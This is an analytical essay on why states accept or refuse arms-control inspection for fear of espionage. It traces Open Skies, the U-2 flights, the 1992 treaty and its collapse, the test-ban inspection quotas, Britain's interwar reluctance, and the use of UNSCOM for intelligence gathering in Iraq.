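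The choice of launchers is persuasive evidence, since it is hard to see why the negotiators would have preferred them unless they were easier to monitor. The comparison between 1964 and 1972 is weaker evidence, because the Soviet Union's position had also changed. Coe and Vaynman mention in a footnote that a freeze in 1964 would have left it with fewer weapons than the United States. By 1972 it had largely caught up in missiles, which gave it a second reason to sign, unrelated to satellites.

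In the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up their land-based intermediate-range missiles. Satellites could not keep track of these missiles because their mobile launchers could move at night. In the first round of negotiations, from 1980 to 1983, the United States proposed inspections anywhere and at any time, and the Soviet Union refused. As a treaty became more likely, American officials realized that Soviet inspectors could use the same right to look into plants working on stealth aircraft and radar. Critics inside the government called the plan the "Fruit Loops" proposal, because it would have let the Soviets inspect a breakfast cereal factory. The CIA recommended dropping on-site inspections.

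The negotiators eventually settled for much narrower access. One Soviet factory made both the SS-20 missile, which the treaty would ban, and the SS-25, which it would allow. Their first stages were identical, so the Americans developed a scanner for the factory gate that could measure the second stage through the missile's container without showing the inspectors how the SS-25 worked. Both sides knew that the Soviet Union might still be able to hide some violations. In the model's terms, they accepted a somewhat lower τ to keep a′ down.

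This is the best support for the theory in the Cold War material, because the two governments argued about this balance until the last weeks and signed once they had found it. But the Soviet leadership had also changed. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985, and his advisers concluded that the military had exaggerated the danger of inspection. At a Politburo meeting in August 1986, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev objected that foreign inspectors would "see all that shame," meaning how weak and disorganized Soviet divisions in Europe were. The politicians overruled him. Coe and Vaynman treat the decision as a new and more accurate judgment of the trade-off. Akhromeev's objection also shows that some officials opposed inspection to protect their reputations, and earlier Soviet leaders may have listened to such officials without knowing their motive.

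Coe and Vaynman report that the United States sometimes proposed inspections it would not have considered safe for itself, confident that Moscow would refuse. Eisenhower's private remarks suggest that he was not doing this in 1955, though his Joint Chiefs wanted to keep inspectors away from many things.

Coe and Vaynman also apply the theory to Iraq after 1991 and to the great powers between the world wars. They calculate that the arms races in all their cases account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. This figure measures how important the cases are, not how much spending safe inspection would have prevented.

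### Why didn't the refusal give the Soviet Union away?

According to a well-known argument in economics, if the Soviet Union refused inspection because it was weak, the Americans should have been able to work that out. Suppose a state has 30, 100 or 300 bombers, each equally likely as far as its rival knows, and wants to seem as strong as possible. If it says nothing, the rival will guess the average, about 143. A state with 300 bombers will therefore invite inspectors. The rival then knows that any state that refuses has 30 or 100, so a state with 100 will invite them too. Only a state with 30 has any reason to refuse, so the rival can infer its strength from the refusal.

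*From Design to Disclosure* (2024) summarizes the argument economists call unraveling: when the informed side conceals something, the other side assumes the worst and acts in a way that makes concealment unprofitable. But American analysts responded to Soviet secrecy by predicting hundreds of bombers that did not exist. The argument failed in this case, most likely because a strong Soviet Union would also have refused inspection.

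*Covert learning and disclosure* (2023) names two standard reasons why unraveling can fail. Disclosure may harm the side that discloses, or the other side may be unsure what the informed side is able to disclose. According to *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026), the harm must be so large that some of those with good news would do worse by proving it than if everyone assumed the worst about them. Wounded pride would hardly have harmed a strong Soviet Union that much, but losing its bombers on the ground because it had shown the Americans where they were could have.

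*Military Strategy, Private Information, and War* (Lindsey 2015) develops this military reason for silence. It begins with a case where showing strength worked. In September 1862, during the American Civil War, a Confederate army surrounded a Union garrison at Munfordville, Kentucky, and demanded its surrender. The Union commander, John Wilder, suspected a bluff. The Confederates let him ride along their lines and count the guns, and he surrendered. Their advantage was so large that it did not matter what he learned.

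In many wars, a defender that learns about an attacker's forces can prepare better for the attack. Lindsey imagines an attacker who can choose between two plans and a defender who has to prepare for one of them. If the attack would succeed half the time against a defender who had prepared for the wrong plan, it might succeed only 30 percent of the time against one who had prepared for the right plan. An attacker that reveals its forces to get a better bargain may give away its plan, and it can lose more on the battlefield than it gains in negotiation. Lindsey shows that strong and weak states may then both stay silent, even if they could prove their strength without spending anything. Before invading Sicily in 1943, for example, the Allies hid their weakness in the eastern Mediterranean by pretending to have a large army ready to attack Greece. In 1944 they also hid a real strength, the artificial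 harbors that made a landing in Normandy practical.

Lindsey assumes that both sides know the overall balance of forces and are uncertain only about how good a particular plan is, whereas the Soviet Union was hiding the balance. Still, his argument helps to explain 1955 because the same photographs would have shown both how many bombers the Soviet Union had and where they were. A Soviet Union with 300 bombers would also have wanted to hide their locations, so its rival could not take a refusal as proof that it had only 30, which would have been more embarrassing to reveal.

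Strong states may have other reasons to hide their strength. In *Feigning Weakness*, Slantchev (2010) argues that a strong state may pretend to be weak in a crisis so that it can surprise its opponent if war comes. In *Strategic Uncertainty As a Cause of War*, Meirowitz and Sartori (2008) show that states can benefit from keeping each other guessing about how much they have armed, even though this creates a risk of war. Lindsey points out that strong states in Slantchev's model would reveal their strength if they had a reliable way to do it. Inspection gives them one, so the model explains ordinary crisis bargaining better than it explains a refusal of inspectors.

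In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) explain why even an armed state might refuse perfectly reliable inspections that cost almost nothing. In their model, a big power must decide whether to attack a small power that may or may not have advanced weapons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the big power would gain 1 by attacking an unarmed state but lose 3 by attacking an armed one. If it leaves an armed state alone, it loses 1 if that state's leader is an ordinary person and 10 if the leader is reckless. When there is a 10 percent chance of recklessness, the big power's average loss from waiting is 1.9, which is less than 3, so it holds back. But if it takes the display of weapons as a sign of recklessness, it will expect to lose 10 by waiting and will attack. Armed states therefore keep their weapons hidden, and unarmed states can protect themselves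 by staying silent too. The model also allows an outcome in which every state discloses, so it shows that silence is possible, not that it must occur.

Khrushchev's fear that some Americans would attack if they learned how weak the Soviet Union was closely resembles the danger in Baliga and Sjöström's model. The model's explanation for why strong states hide their weapons, that they worry about looking reckless, fits him much less well. He evidently did not have that worry, since he was happy to display bombers and boast about missiles. Baliga and Sjöström also find that uncertainty can replace weapons, because a state that its rival already fears has less need to arm, but the Soviet Union built thousands of warheads while keeping its secrets.

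The Americans could also infer little about Soviet strength from the refusal, because the Soviet government had been turning away inspectors since 1946 and might have refused even if it was strong. Suppose the Americans had thought it equally likely that the Soviet Union was strong or weak, and that a weak one would certainly refuse. If a strong one would refuse only one time in five, a refusal should have raised the probability of weakness from 50 to 83 percent. If a strong one would refuse four times in five, the probability should have risen only to 56 percent.

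### Domestic politics and the pursuit of superiority

Some earlier scholars recognized the problem of espionage but thought domestic politics was the greater obstacle to arms control. In the United States, a treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so a minority can block one by insisting that the other side will cheat. Coe and Vaynman reply that such disputes are largely about how much monitoring is enough. If inspection gave away no secrets, the two governments could agree to as much monitoring as the most suspicious senators wanted.

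More inspection can win over opponents who are worried about cheating, but not those who dislike any agreement with the enemy and use verification as a respectable argument against one. Coe and Vaynman's theory doesn't account for opponents like Lieutenant Colonel Corso, who reviewed the Quantico papers in 1955. He thought that Communists could not be trusted at all, and more inspectors would probably not have changed his mind.

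Vaynman has since given domestic politics a larger, though different, role. In *Enemies in Agreement*, Vaynman (2026) counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713 and argues that political upheaval inside a country can make them more likely. When a rival's leadership changes, a government becomes less sure that the rival will cheat, and an agreement with intrusive monitoring may become worth the risk. The Soviet Union after Stalin's death seems to fit this description. The United States showed more interest in an agreement and insisted on extensive inspection. But the inspection Washington needed to justify the risk made an agreement too risky for Moscow, so upheaval alone could not overcome the trade-off.

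Another explanation is that states avoid arms control because they want to win. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, distinguishes three aims of arms control: disarmament, stability and advantage over the other side. Coe and Vaynman cite him for the finding that the United States favored limits on weapons in which the Soviet Union was ahead. They answer that even a government that wants superiority should prefer to get it as cheaply as possible. If both sides expect the United States to stay ahead, they could sign an agreement that preserves its lead and save the cost of the race. Maurer's account does not really conflict with this, since he thinks successful agreements have served several aims at once, citing the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses.

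Stassen's proposed freeze of 1955 would have been a bargain of this kind, but the Joint Chiefs doubted that the Soviet Union would accept permanent inferiority. In Coe and Vaynman's model, the stronger state can sometimes win the weaker one's consent by settling their other disputes more generously, provided that inspection does not reveal too much. In 1955 that would have meant American concessions on something like Germany or the bases around the Soviet Union. The United States was not offering any, and some of its officials believed that the Soviet position would improve with time. The American desire for superiority may therefore have mattered more than Coe and Vaynman allow, because it made the United States unwilling to make the concessions that might have led the Soviet Union to accept inspection.

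## What happened after the refusal?

The United States kept photographing the Soviet Union without permission, as it had since before the Geneva summit. *The Central Intelligence Agency and Overhead Reconnaissance* (Pedlow and Welzenbach, 1992) describes how American bombers fitted with cameras looked for gaps in the Soviet radar network and darted inland to photograph whatever they could reach. One flew 450 miles into Siberia. In 1950 Soviet fighters began attacking planes that came near the border, and that April they shot down a U.S. Navy patrol plane over the Baltic.

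In late 1954, Eisenhower authorized the U-2, a spy plane meant to fly too high for Soviet fighters. He gave it to the CIA and to civilian pilots because he feared that losing a military plane deep inside the Soviet Union could lead to war. While his Open Skies offer was still under discussion, he said he would give it "one shot" and fly the U-2 if the Soviets refused. Pedlow and Welzenbach show that he doubted from the start that invading Soviet airspace was prudent or proper, and that he allowed the flights only reluctantly. He probably would have preferred Soviet consent, which would make the offer more than a formality, but he intended to get photographs either way.

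### Balloons and the first U-2 flights

The U.S. Air Force first tried balloons. In January 1956 it began releasing them from Western Europe with cameras attached, so that the wind would carry them across the Soviet Union and China. It told the public they were for weather research. Many drifted too far south, others came down early, and Soviet fighters shot down others. The Air Force launched 516 balloons and got useful photographs from 34. The Soviet government protested loudly and displayed captured balloons and cameras in Moscow. Eisenhower stopped the project in February because he thought the pictures were not worth the irritation it caused.

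The U-2 flew at about 70,000 feet. CIA officials assured Eisenhower that Soviet radar would probably miss it or pick it up only occasionally. Some of the agency's analysts concluded in May 1956 that the Soviets would detect the plane, but the project's managers seem to have paid little attention.

On 4 July 1956 a U-2 took off from Wiesbaden in West Germany, crossed Poland and Belorussia, and photographed the naval shipyards at Leningrad. Khrushchev learned of the flight that morning and then went to the American embassy's Independence Day reception, where he drank to Eisenhower's health. According to his son Sergei, in American Heritage, he was fuming inside. Another U-2 flew over Moscow the next day.

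Soviet radar operators detected the U-2s but lost track of them around Moscow and Leningrad. Fighter pilots tried to intercept the planes but could not climb high enough. American analysts studying the film found tiny images of Soviet fighters below the U-2, some still climbing and others already falling away.

### Why Moscow protested so quietly

The Soviet government sent a protest note on 10 July, claiming that a twin-engine American bomber had made the first two flights. The note described their routes but left out Moscow and Leningrad. The US government answered, truthfully, that no American military plane had been there.

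Moscow protested several later flights, but it publicized the U-2 much less than the balloons. It had wreckage to show from the balloons, whereas a public complaint about the U-2 would have revealed that it could not stop the flights, a weakness Khrushchev was trying to hide. He did not even mention them to Eisenhower at Camp David in 1959. In American Heritage, Sergei compares the flights to someone looking into his father's bedroom, and says his father would not please the Americans by begging them to stop. The Americans also wanted secrecy, because the flights violated international law, so both governments kept them largely from the public for four years.

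Khrushchev's reticence may have been a mistake, because Eisenhower took the protests seriously. He halted flights over the Soviet Union for four months after the note of July 1956 and for sixteen months after another protest in March 1958. When a U-2 photographed Soviet missile and nuclear test sites on 9 April 1960, Moscow said nothing. Eisenhower had already agreed to one more flight, and the silence made him more comfortable with it. His science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, later said the silence was "virtually inviting us to repeat the sortie."

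### What the cameras found

The first flights, sent to look for M-4 bombers, covered nine long-range bomber bases, and analysts found no M-4s at any of them. This contradicts the familiar story, told earlier, that a U-2 photographed 30 M-4s near Leningrad that month and so made the American estimates worse. The finding of no M-4s is better supported because it comes from the CIA's records of the missions. It helped the White House turn down Air Force requests for more B-52s, but the argument over the bomber gap continued because officials could not reveal their evidence.

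In August 1957 U-2s made seven flights over Soviet Central Asia to look for missile and nuclear sites. The Americans did not know exactly where the Soviet Union tested its long-range missiles, so one pilot followed the railroad lines until he came to the range, which had a single launchpad. An analyst named it Tyuratam after a settlement he found on a German map from the Second World War. The pilot of another U-2 flew over the nuclear test site at Semipalatinsk four hours before a half-megaton explosion and unknowingly photographed the plane that was to drop the bomb.

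The U-2 flights did not settle how many missiles the Soviet Union had. By early 1960 they had found no long-range missiles outside the test range. The CIA, the Army and the Navy doubted there were any, but the Air Force thought there might be 100. U-2s made only 24 deep flights over the Soviet Union in four years and photographed about 15 percent of its territory, so the Air Force could still argue that the missiles were in areas that had not been photographed.

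The U-2 photographs also helped the American military prepare to attack the Soviet Union if war came, a use of aerial photography that Molotov had warned about in 1955. Before the U-2 flights, most American information about targets in the Soviet Union dated from the Second World War or shortly afterward. The photographs gave the Defense Department many new targets and more exact positions for old ones. The planes also recorded Soviet radar signals, which helped the Air Force plan routes for its bombers. Eisenhower may have wanted only to guard against surprise attack, but his military would presumably have used photographs from agreed flights in the same way.

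### The 1958 conference on surprise attack

The two governments tried once more to discuss inspection as a protection against surprise attack at a conference of experts that opened in Geneva on 10 November 1958. An American committee under Kistiakowsky had prepared for it that summer, with members including Richard Bissell, who ran the U-2 project for the CIA, and General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force. The Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack (1958) concluded that observation alone would do little to prevent a massive attack, particularly one with missiles, because there would be so little warning. Even unlimited inspection would not be decisive unless the two sides also limited their forces. Bulganin and Molotov had made much the same argument against Open Skies, though with different weapons in mind.

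The Interagency Working Group on Surprise Attack also saw strong signs that the United States would gain more than the Soviet Union from any balanced exchange of inspections. It added that merely discussing the means of surprise attack with the Soviets might have intelligence value.

The Soviet delegation again offered its ground control posts, together with aerial photography of selected areas, according to a statement in CIA files (1958). It tied the posts to steps toward disarmament, while the Western delegations wanted to discuss only the technical side of inspection. The conference never agreed on an agenda and broke up on 18 December. N.Z. Press Association's *Conference at Geneva* reported that Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet first deputy foreign minister, complained as the talks ended that the West had turned them "into a means of preparing a surprise attack." He said the West wanted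 the posts to gather military information. But his government had been proposing such posts since 1955, so his complaint can only have been about who would run them and what Moscow would get in return.

### 1 May 1960

Francis Gary Powers took off from Peshawar in Pakistan on 1 May 1960 to make the first U-2 flight all the way across the Soviet Union. He was supposed to land in Norway. Soviet radar operators picked him up before he reached the border, and near Sverdlovsk an antiaircraft missile exploded just behind his plane. He parachuted down safely. In the confusion Soviet missile crews also shot down one of their own fighters and killed its pilot.

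American officials assumed that Powers was dead and announced that a weather plane had strayed off course from Turkey. Khrushchev let them repeat the story for several days before he revealed that he had the pilot, who had confessed. Eisenhower then took full responsibility. The State Department implied that the United States had a right to keep flying until the Soviet Union opened its borders to inspection. This made Khrushchev furious, his son recalls in American Heritage. He had refused Open Skies because he thought it was espionage, and the Americans were now using his refusal to justify spy flights.

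The leaders of the four powers met in Paris two weeks later. Khrushchev demanded an apology. Eisenhower said he had suspended the flights but would not apologize, and the summit collapsed. The State Department lists a possible arms control or test ban treaty among the subjects on the summit's agenda. According to Time's *The Three Issues*, negotiators had come close to an agreement to ban nuclear tests, which would have ended Moscow's long refusal to accept international inspection. Moscow had already accepted inspectors in Antarctica, but not on its own soil. The test ban might have failed for other reasons, so it is hard to say how much harm the U-2 did. Eisenhower had seen the danger in February, when he told his intelligence advisers that his great asset at the summit was his reputation for honesty, and that the Soviets could ruin it by putting a captured plane on display in Moscow.

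American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union that August, and no U-2 flew over it again.

### Would agreed flights have been better?

Flights under an Open Skies agreement would have served the Americans better than the U-2 in most ways. They could have covered nearly the whole country and returned to the same airfields week after week, as a warning system requires. The U-2 could show what the Soviet Union had built, but it flew too rarely to have much chance of catching preparations for an attack. The government also could not use the U-2's pictures openly. In January 1960 Allen Dulles, the CIA director and brother of the late secretary of state, had to defend his low estimate of Soviet missiles before skeptical senators without telling them about his best evidence.

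The comparison is less clear for the Soviet Union. Under the American plan it would have had a representative on every flight, advance knowledge of where the planes entered and left, and its own pictures of the United States. It got none of these from the U-2. It later built a few high-altitude reconnaissance planes, but apparently never sent one over the continental United States. But refusing kept most of the country out of sight for five more years. If Khrushchev's main aim was to hide how few bombers and missiles he had until he could build more, the U-2 did him less harm than Open Skies would have.

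Without agreed flights, both sides ran the risk that the Soviets would mistake a spy plane for a bomber. When the first U-2s appeared, Khrushchev worried that one of them might be carrying an atomic bomb. According to American Heritage, the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev assured him that a plane built to fly so high could lift little more than a camera. Tupolev was right, but he was guessing about a plane he had never seen, whereas a Soviet officer aboard an agreed flight would have known what it carried.

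### From Bush's proposal to a treaty

In May 1989 President George H. W. Bush revived Open Skies and extended it to all members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. He presented it as a way for the Soviet Union to prove that it had changed. Eisenhower's experts at Quantico had wanted to use inspection as the same kind of test.

Negotiations began in Ottawa in February 1990 and continued in Budapest, Vienna and Helsinki. The Soviet delegation still worried about espionage. It feared that Western countries, which had better aircraft and sensors, would learn much more than the Soviet Union could from the same number of flights. It wanted to keep some areas closed, limit the number of flights and the quality of the equipment, have all countries use a common pool of aircraft, and share whatever the cameras recorded. Western governments thought that a country that could close areas for security reasons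 would close the ones they most wanted to see.

The talks made little progress until the Soviet Union was collapsing. The new Russian government then agreed to open its entire territory, and 24 states signed the Treaty on Open Skies in Helsinki on 24 March 1992. It came into force ten years later, after Russia and Belarus ratified it. Its rules differed substantially from Eisenhower's proposal.

| | American plan of 1955 | U-2 flights | 1992 treaty |
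|---|---|---|---|
| Number of flights | Almost unlimited | 24 deep flights in four years | An annual quota for each country |
| Cameras | No stated limit | The best available | Resolution no finer than 30 centimeters |
| Role of the country below | A representative aboard | None | Inspects the plane, sends observers and may supply its own plane |
| Who gets the pictures | The country that took them | The United States | Any member that pays for copies |

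Each country had to accept a fixed number of flights a year and could make up to the same number itself. The full quota for the United States was 42. A country could restrict a flight for reasons of air safety but not to protect military secrets. The Soviet Union had therefore lost the argument over closed areas, but Russia got much of what Soviet negotiators had wanted on equipment and sharing.

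Resolution means the smallest detail a picture can show. At 30 centimeters, an analyst can tell a tank from a truck or count the bombers on a runway, but will learn little about how the tank or bomber works. Members could use infrared sensors and radar as well as ordinary cameras, but only types that every member could buy. They could not record radio or radar signals, as the U-2 had. Before a flight, experts from the host country could check the aircraft for hidden equipment. A host that was still suspicious could insist that the visitors use one of the host's planes. Some proposals for inspecting AI data centers also restrict the instruments rather than the places.

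Sharing the photographs dealt with another part of the problem. The country being overflown could get copies of all the photographs, so it knew what it had revealed. Small countries with little ability to gather intelligence themselves could see what the large ones saw.

The rules of the 1992 Open Skies Treaty would not have satisfied Khrushchev in 1955, because photographs with a resolution of 30 centimeters would still have shown where Soviet bombers were and how few there were. By 1992 the Americans had known both the locations and the numbers for decades, and Russia had thousands of warheads with which to answer an attack. The treaty protected technical secrets and kept any country from gaining an advantage through better equipment, but it could leave locations unprotected because they were no longer much of a secret.

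The Open Skies Treaty worked for a long time. In *Open Skies Treaty*, Bell and Wier (2019) count 1,426 flights, including more than 500 by the United States and its allies over Russia, and report that no member tried to use forbidden equipment on a flight. During the conflict in Ukraine in 2014, the United States and its allies used treaty flights to photograph Russian forces and could show the results to other governments without revealing their own intelligence methods. In August 2017 a Russian military plane photographed Washington from low altitude, passing near the White House and the Pentagon.

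### How the treaty lost its two largest members

By then the members were quarreling over access. Russia limited flights over Kaliningrad, its territory between Poland and Lithuania, to 500 kilometers after a Polish plane zigzagged across it in 2014 and disrupted civilian air traffic. It also refused flights close to its border with Abkhazia and South Ossetia, Georgian regions that it recognizes as independent states. The United States responded by restricting Russian flights over Hawaii and over a missile defense base in Alaska. In September 2019 Russia turned away an American and Canadian flight over a large military exercise, the kind of activity the treaty was meant to let members observe.

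American officials also complained about espionage. In 2016 Lieutenant General Vincent Stewart, director of the Defense Intelligence Agency, warned Congress that Russia might gain an unfair advantage by processing pictures from its new digital cameras. President Donald Trump announced on 21 May 2020 that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty. His secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, cited Russia's restrictions on flights and said that Moscow also appeared to be using the pictures to plan precision strikes on infrastructure in the United States and Europe.

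Bell and Wier, who wanted to keep the treaty, had answered Stewart the year before. They pointed out that American experts had examined the new Russian camera and certified that it met the rules, and that Russia could buy sharper pictures from commercial satellite companies and process them in the same way. This is a good answer to the claim that the treaty gave Russia something it could not get elsewhere. But Bell and Wier also argue that flights over Russia are valuable to the United States because a plane can choose its route, turn back for a second look and arrive at short notice. Russian planes over America could do the same. The flights probably helped Russian planners a little, as American flights must have helped American planners. Whether that was a reason to leave depends on how much the United States and its allies got in return, and they had flown over Russia far more often than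 Russia had flown over the United States.

The American withdrawal took effect on 22 November 2020. Russia then asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass their pictures of Russia to the United States. In January 2021 it said they had not given that guarantee and that it would leave as well. Sharing had been a safeguard while both countries were members, but now American allies could photograph Russia and give Washington the pictures, while Russia could no longer fly over the United States. The Biden administration told Moscow in May that the United States would not rejoin. Vladimir Putin signed the law on Russia's withdrawal on 7 June, and Russia left in December.

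## Have inspections been used for spying, and do only weak states fear it?

By the time the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, its officials were complaining about Russian espionage much as Khrushchev had complained about American espionage. The United States was by then the stronger power, so weakness cannot be the only reason for such complaints. Disputes over other weapons, including some between other countries, give a better idea of when the fear of spying is justified and which states have it.

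### Three inspections or seven

In 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons and began to negotiate a permanent ban. Seismographs could pick up underground explosions from far away, but seismologists could not always tell them from earthquakes, so the Western governments wanted to inspect the sites of suspicious tremors. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, Khrushchev often said that three visits a year would be enough and any more would amount to spying.

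Suppose, with invented numbers, that seismographs recorded 20 unexplained tremors a year and one was a secret test. Inspectors who visited three of the sites at random would have a 15 percent chance of going to the right one, and visiting seven would raise the chance to 35 percent. But each visit would also take foreigners to a place the Soviet government had not chosen.

Khrushchev explained this fear most clearly in July 1962, when he discussed a different American plan with Ambassador Llewellyn Thompson. In its first stage, the two countries would cut their missiles by 30 percent and open 30 percent of their territory to inspectors. Thompson gave the example of a Soviet Union divided into ten zones, of which inspectors would see three. The National Security Archive's *Minutes of the Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev and U.S. Ambassador* (1962), the Soviet record, gives Khrushchev's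 reply that the Americans would not ask for Sakhalin, an island in the Pacific, because it had no intercontinental missiles. He said there were only a few missile bases and the Americans knew where they were, so they could easily arrange to inspect them all. Opening a third of a country may therefore expose nearly all its important secrets if they are concentrated in that third.

A few days later Thompson cabled that Khrushchev was obsessed with the idea that the Americans wanted to locate his missiles, but that "probably more important he wants to conceal his relative weakness." The telegram appears in the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the conversation. Thompson was only inferring that Khrushchev wanted to hide weakness, but he knew him and drew the inference at the time, and Khrushchev gave the same reason in his memoirs. Thompson also told Khrushchev that secrecy was losing its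 value, and American satellites had by then been photographing the Soviet Union for almost two years.

After the Cuban missile crisis that autumn, Khrushchev offered to accept two or three test-ban inspections a year. He believed the American negotiator Arthur Dean had said two to four would be enough. Dean insisted he had said eight to ten, in conversations held without an interpreter. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), written on 28 December 1962, Kennedy pointed out that even eight to ten was far fewer than the 12 to 20 Washington had wanted before. He offered to accept any reasonable precaution against spying on the way to a site, as long as the inspectors could be sure they had reached the right place. He conceded that a suspicious tremor might occur near a highly sensitive defense installation and called this a real problem.

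By early 1963 Khrushchev was offering three inspections a year and Washington was asking for seven. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) describes both numbers as political judgments about how much uncertainty each government should tolerate. In April, according to the press account *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban*, the Western governments suggested about 30 inspections over seven years. Khrushchev's offer would have allowed 21 over the same period. It's hard to believe that nine more escorted visits would have exposed the Soviet Union to espionage if the first 21 did not.

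Khrushchev nevertheless withdrew his offer in July, when the American envoy Averell Harriman came to Moscow. He told Harriman he would not accept a single inspection. When Harriman assured him that the United States did not intend to spy, Khrushchev compared the Americans to a cat that promises to eat only mice and leave the bacon alone. Harriman said someone could stay in the room to watch the cat. Khrushchev answered that the cat would take the bacon as soon as the man turned his head, as Harriman reported in *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*.

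In the same meeting Khrushchev again offered to admit foreign inspectors to ground control posts. Harriman asked whether they could visit missile bases too, and Khrushchev said no. His refusal fits the fear he had described to Thompson. But he also had less reason to make concessions by then, because since August 1962 the Western governments had been offering a treaty that would ban all tests except underground ones and require no inspectors. The three governments signed such a treaty on 5 August 1963.

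No inspector visited the site of a Soviet tremor under these proposals, so nobody can say whether the Americans would have used the visits to spy. The United States did not always negotiate in earnest. In 1962, Kennedy considered supporting a British plan with fewer inspections, partly because he was fairly sure that the Soviets would reject it and be blamed.

### Britain and the bare cupboard

Thirty years earlier, British officials had resisted inspectors because they feared what an ally might see. Governments at the disarmament conference that opened in Geneva in 1932 discussed limits on armies and air forces. These limits were hard to check from outside, since a factory that made airliners could switch to bombers and a country with conscription could quickly call up trained men. France wanted inspectors mainly to make sure Germany did not rearm. By September 1933 rigid inspection had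 become its "bedrock" policy, according to the Otago Daily Times' *Quest of Disarmament* (1933).

Coe and Vaynman quote British cabinet papers on why Britain was reluctant to accept inspections. In 1932 the Admiralty, which ran the navy, warned that inspectors might discover that some stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level." It considered low stocks acceptable only as long as other countries did not know about them. Its minister, the First Lord, spoke of "the bareness of the cupboard." Britain had promised in the Locarno treaty of 1925 to help France if Germany attacked, and ministers worried that the French would stop relying on this promise if they saw how low British stocks were.

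These papers are better evidence than anything available for Khrushchev in 1955, because officials wrote them for colleagues while they were deciding what to do. In public, ministers avoided the subject. In December 1933 a member of Parliament asked Eden, a junior foreign minister, whether Britain still supported the French plan for supervising arms. Eden replied that he did not know what the member understood by the French plan (Hansard, 1933). The next July the foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, told the House of Commons that governments had not agreed on any form of supervision but none had explicitly rejected the principle (Hansard, 1934). Britain could hardly give its real reason without revealing what it wanted to hide. The Soviet government had the same difficulty in 1955, so its public objections to Open Skies are a poor guide to its motives.

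Britain was not a weak state overall. It had one of the world's two largest navies and had accepted limits on its battleships in the Washington and London naval treaties. Those treaties needed no inspectors because battleships took years to build and shipyards could not hide them. The United States, another leading naval power, also disliked inspection. American officials feared that the Japanese would learn too much about the defenses of the Philippines, which the United States then ruled.

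The conference failed to limit armies or air forces. Coe and Vaynman blame British resistance to inspection for this, but they probably give it too much weight. Hitler took Germany out of the conference in October 1933 and was determined to rearm, and it is hard to imagine him admitting French inspectors even if Britain had agreed to do the same. British officials were right that inspectors would have found empty stores. It is impossible to know whether France would then have lost faith in the Locarno promise.

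### What American intelligence did in Iraq

Iraq had to accept inspectors after its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War. The Security Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, while the International Atomic Energy Agency dealt with the nuclear program. During the same years, the United States was secretly helping Iraqis who wanted to overthrow Saddam Hussein.

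Saddam's Special Security Office hid his weapons programs and guarded him. Inspectors had to question its staff and search its buildings to find out whether the programs had ended, but in doing so they might also learn how to get past his bodyguards. His palaces raised the same problem, because they were large enough to hide weapons work and he slept in them. According to Coe and Vaynman, almost every inspection that Iraq obstructed involved such sites. On captured tapes of Saddam's meetings, he and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime.

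American intelligence did use the inspections to spy. In 1996 and 1997 UNSCOM inspectors carried commercial scanners that picked up the coded radio messages of Saddam's security forces. They sent the recordings to Britain, Israel and the United States for analysis, according to American and UN officials cited in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM* (Lippman and Gellman, 1999). UNSCOM's leaders knew about this operation and wanted it because the messages helped them find out how Iraq was hiding weapons. American officials said that any other intelligence they received was a by-product, according to *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* (Lippman and Goshko, 1999). That may be true of this operation, since the same men were protecting Saddam and moving the weapons.

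A second operation had much less to do with weapons. UNSCOM watched more than 300 Iraqi sites by video camera. Its inspectors drove out to collect the tapes until March 1996, when it began sending the pictures to Baghdad by radio through relay stations. Gellman (1999), in *U.S. Spied on Iraq Via U.N.*, reported that the American technicians who built the stations were intelligence operatives. They hid antennas in the equipment and placed some stations near important links in the Iraqi army's communications. The antennas picked up microwave signals between commanders and their troops, which aircraft and satellites could rarely intercept. Neither UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, nor his successor, Richard Butler, knew. An UNSCOM inspector told Gellman that the commission had no interest in when Iraq's V Corps rotated its troops.

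Gellman relied on documents and anonymous government employees. Ekeus did not believe the story, because Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart and should have noticed anything odd. The State Department's spokesman would neither confirm nor deny it. Even so, the account is detailed, and one American official told Gellman that Washington wanted its own source so that it would not have to depend on an international body that might change how it worked. Officials had also considered the risk that discovery would discredit arms inspection, and judged it low enough to go ahead.

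The most serious allegation has less support. Scott Ritter, an American who had been a senior UNSCOM inspector, claimed that the CIA had put paramilitary officers on inspection teams. He said that nine CIA officials were in Iraq with a team during a coup attempt in June 1996 and might have orchestrated it. CBS News, citing the New York Times, noted that he did not prove all his claims. In the United Nations' *Secretary-General Replies to 'Washington Post' Story on UNSCOM Assisting United States Intelligence* (1999), Kofi Annan, the UN secretary-general, denied a report that he was convinced UNSCOM had helped American intelligence.

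It is harder to tell how much the spying reduced Iraqi cooperation. Iraq had been deceiving inspectors since 1991, years before the operations that Gellman and his colleagues described. It hid most of its biological weapons program until Saddam's son-in-law defected in 1995. At first, Iraq obstructed inspectors largely because it had weapons to hide. It had suspended its programs by 1996 but kept blocking inspectors from palaces and security offices. Fear for Saddam's safety explains this later obstruction much better.

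In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq, and one of their main targets was Saddam's sleeping quarters outside Baghdad. Iraq then refused to let the inspectors return. Newspapers reported the spying over the next three months, too late to have caused the refusal, but the reports made it easier to defend. The Arms Control Association thought they might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. A UN panel recommended a new monitoring system staffed by UN employees instead of experts on loan from governments, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. Inspectors did not go back until November 2002.

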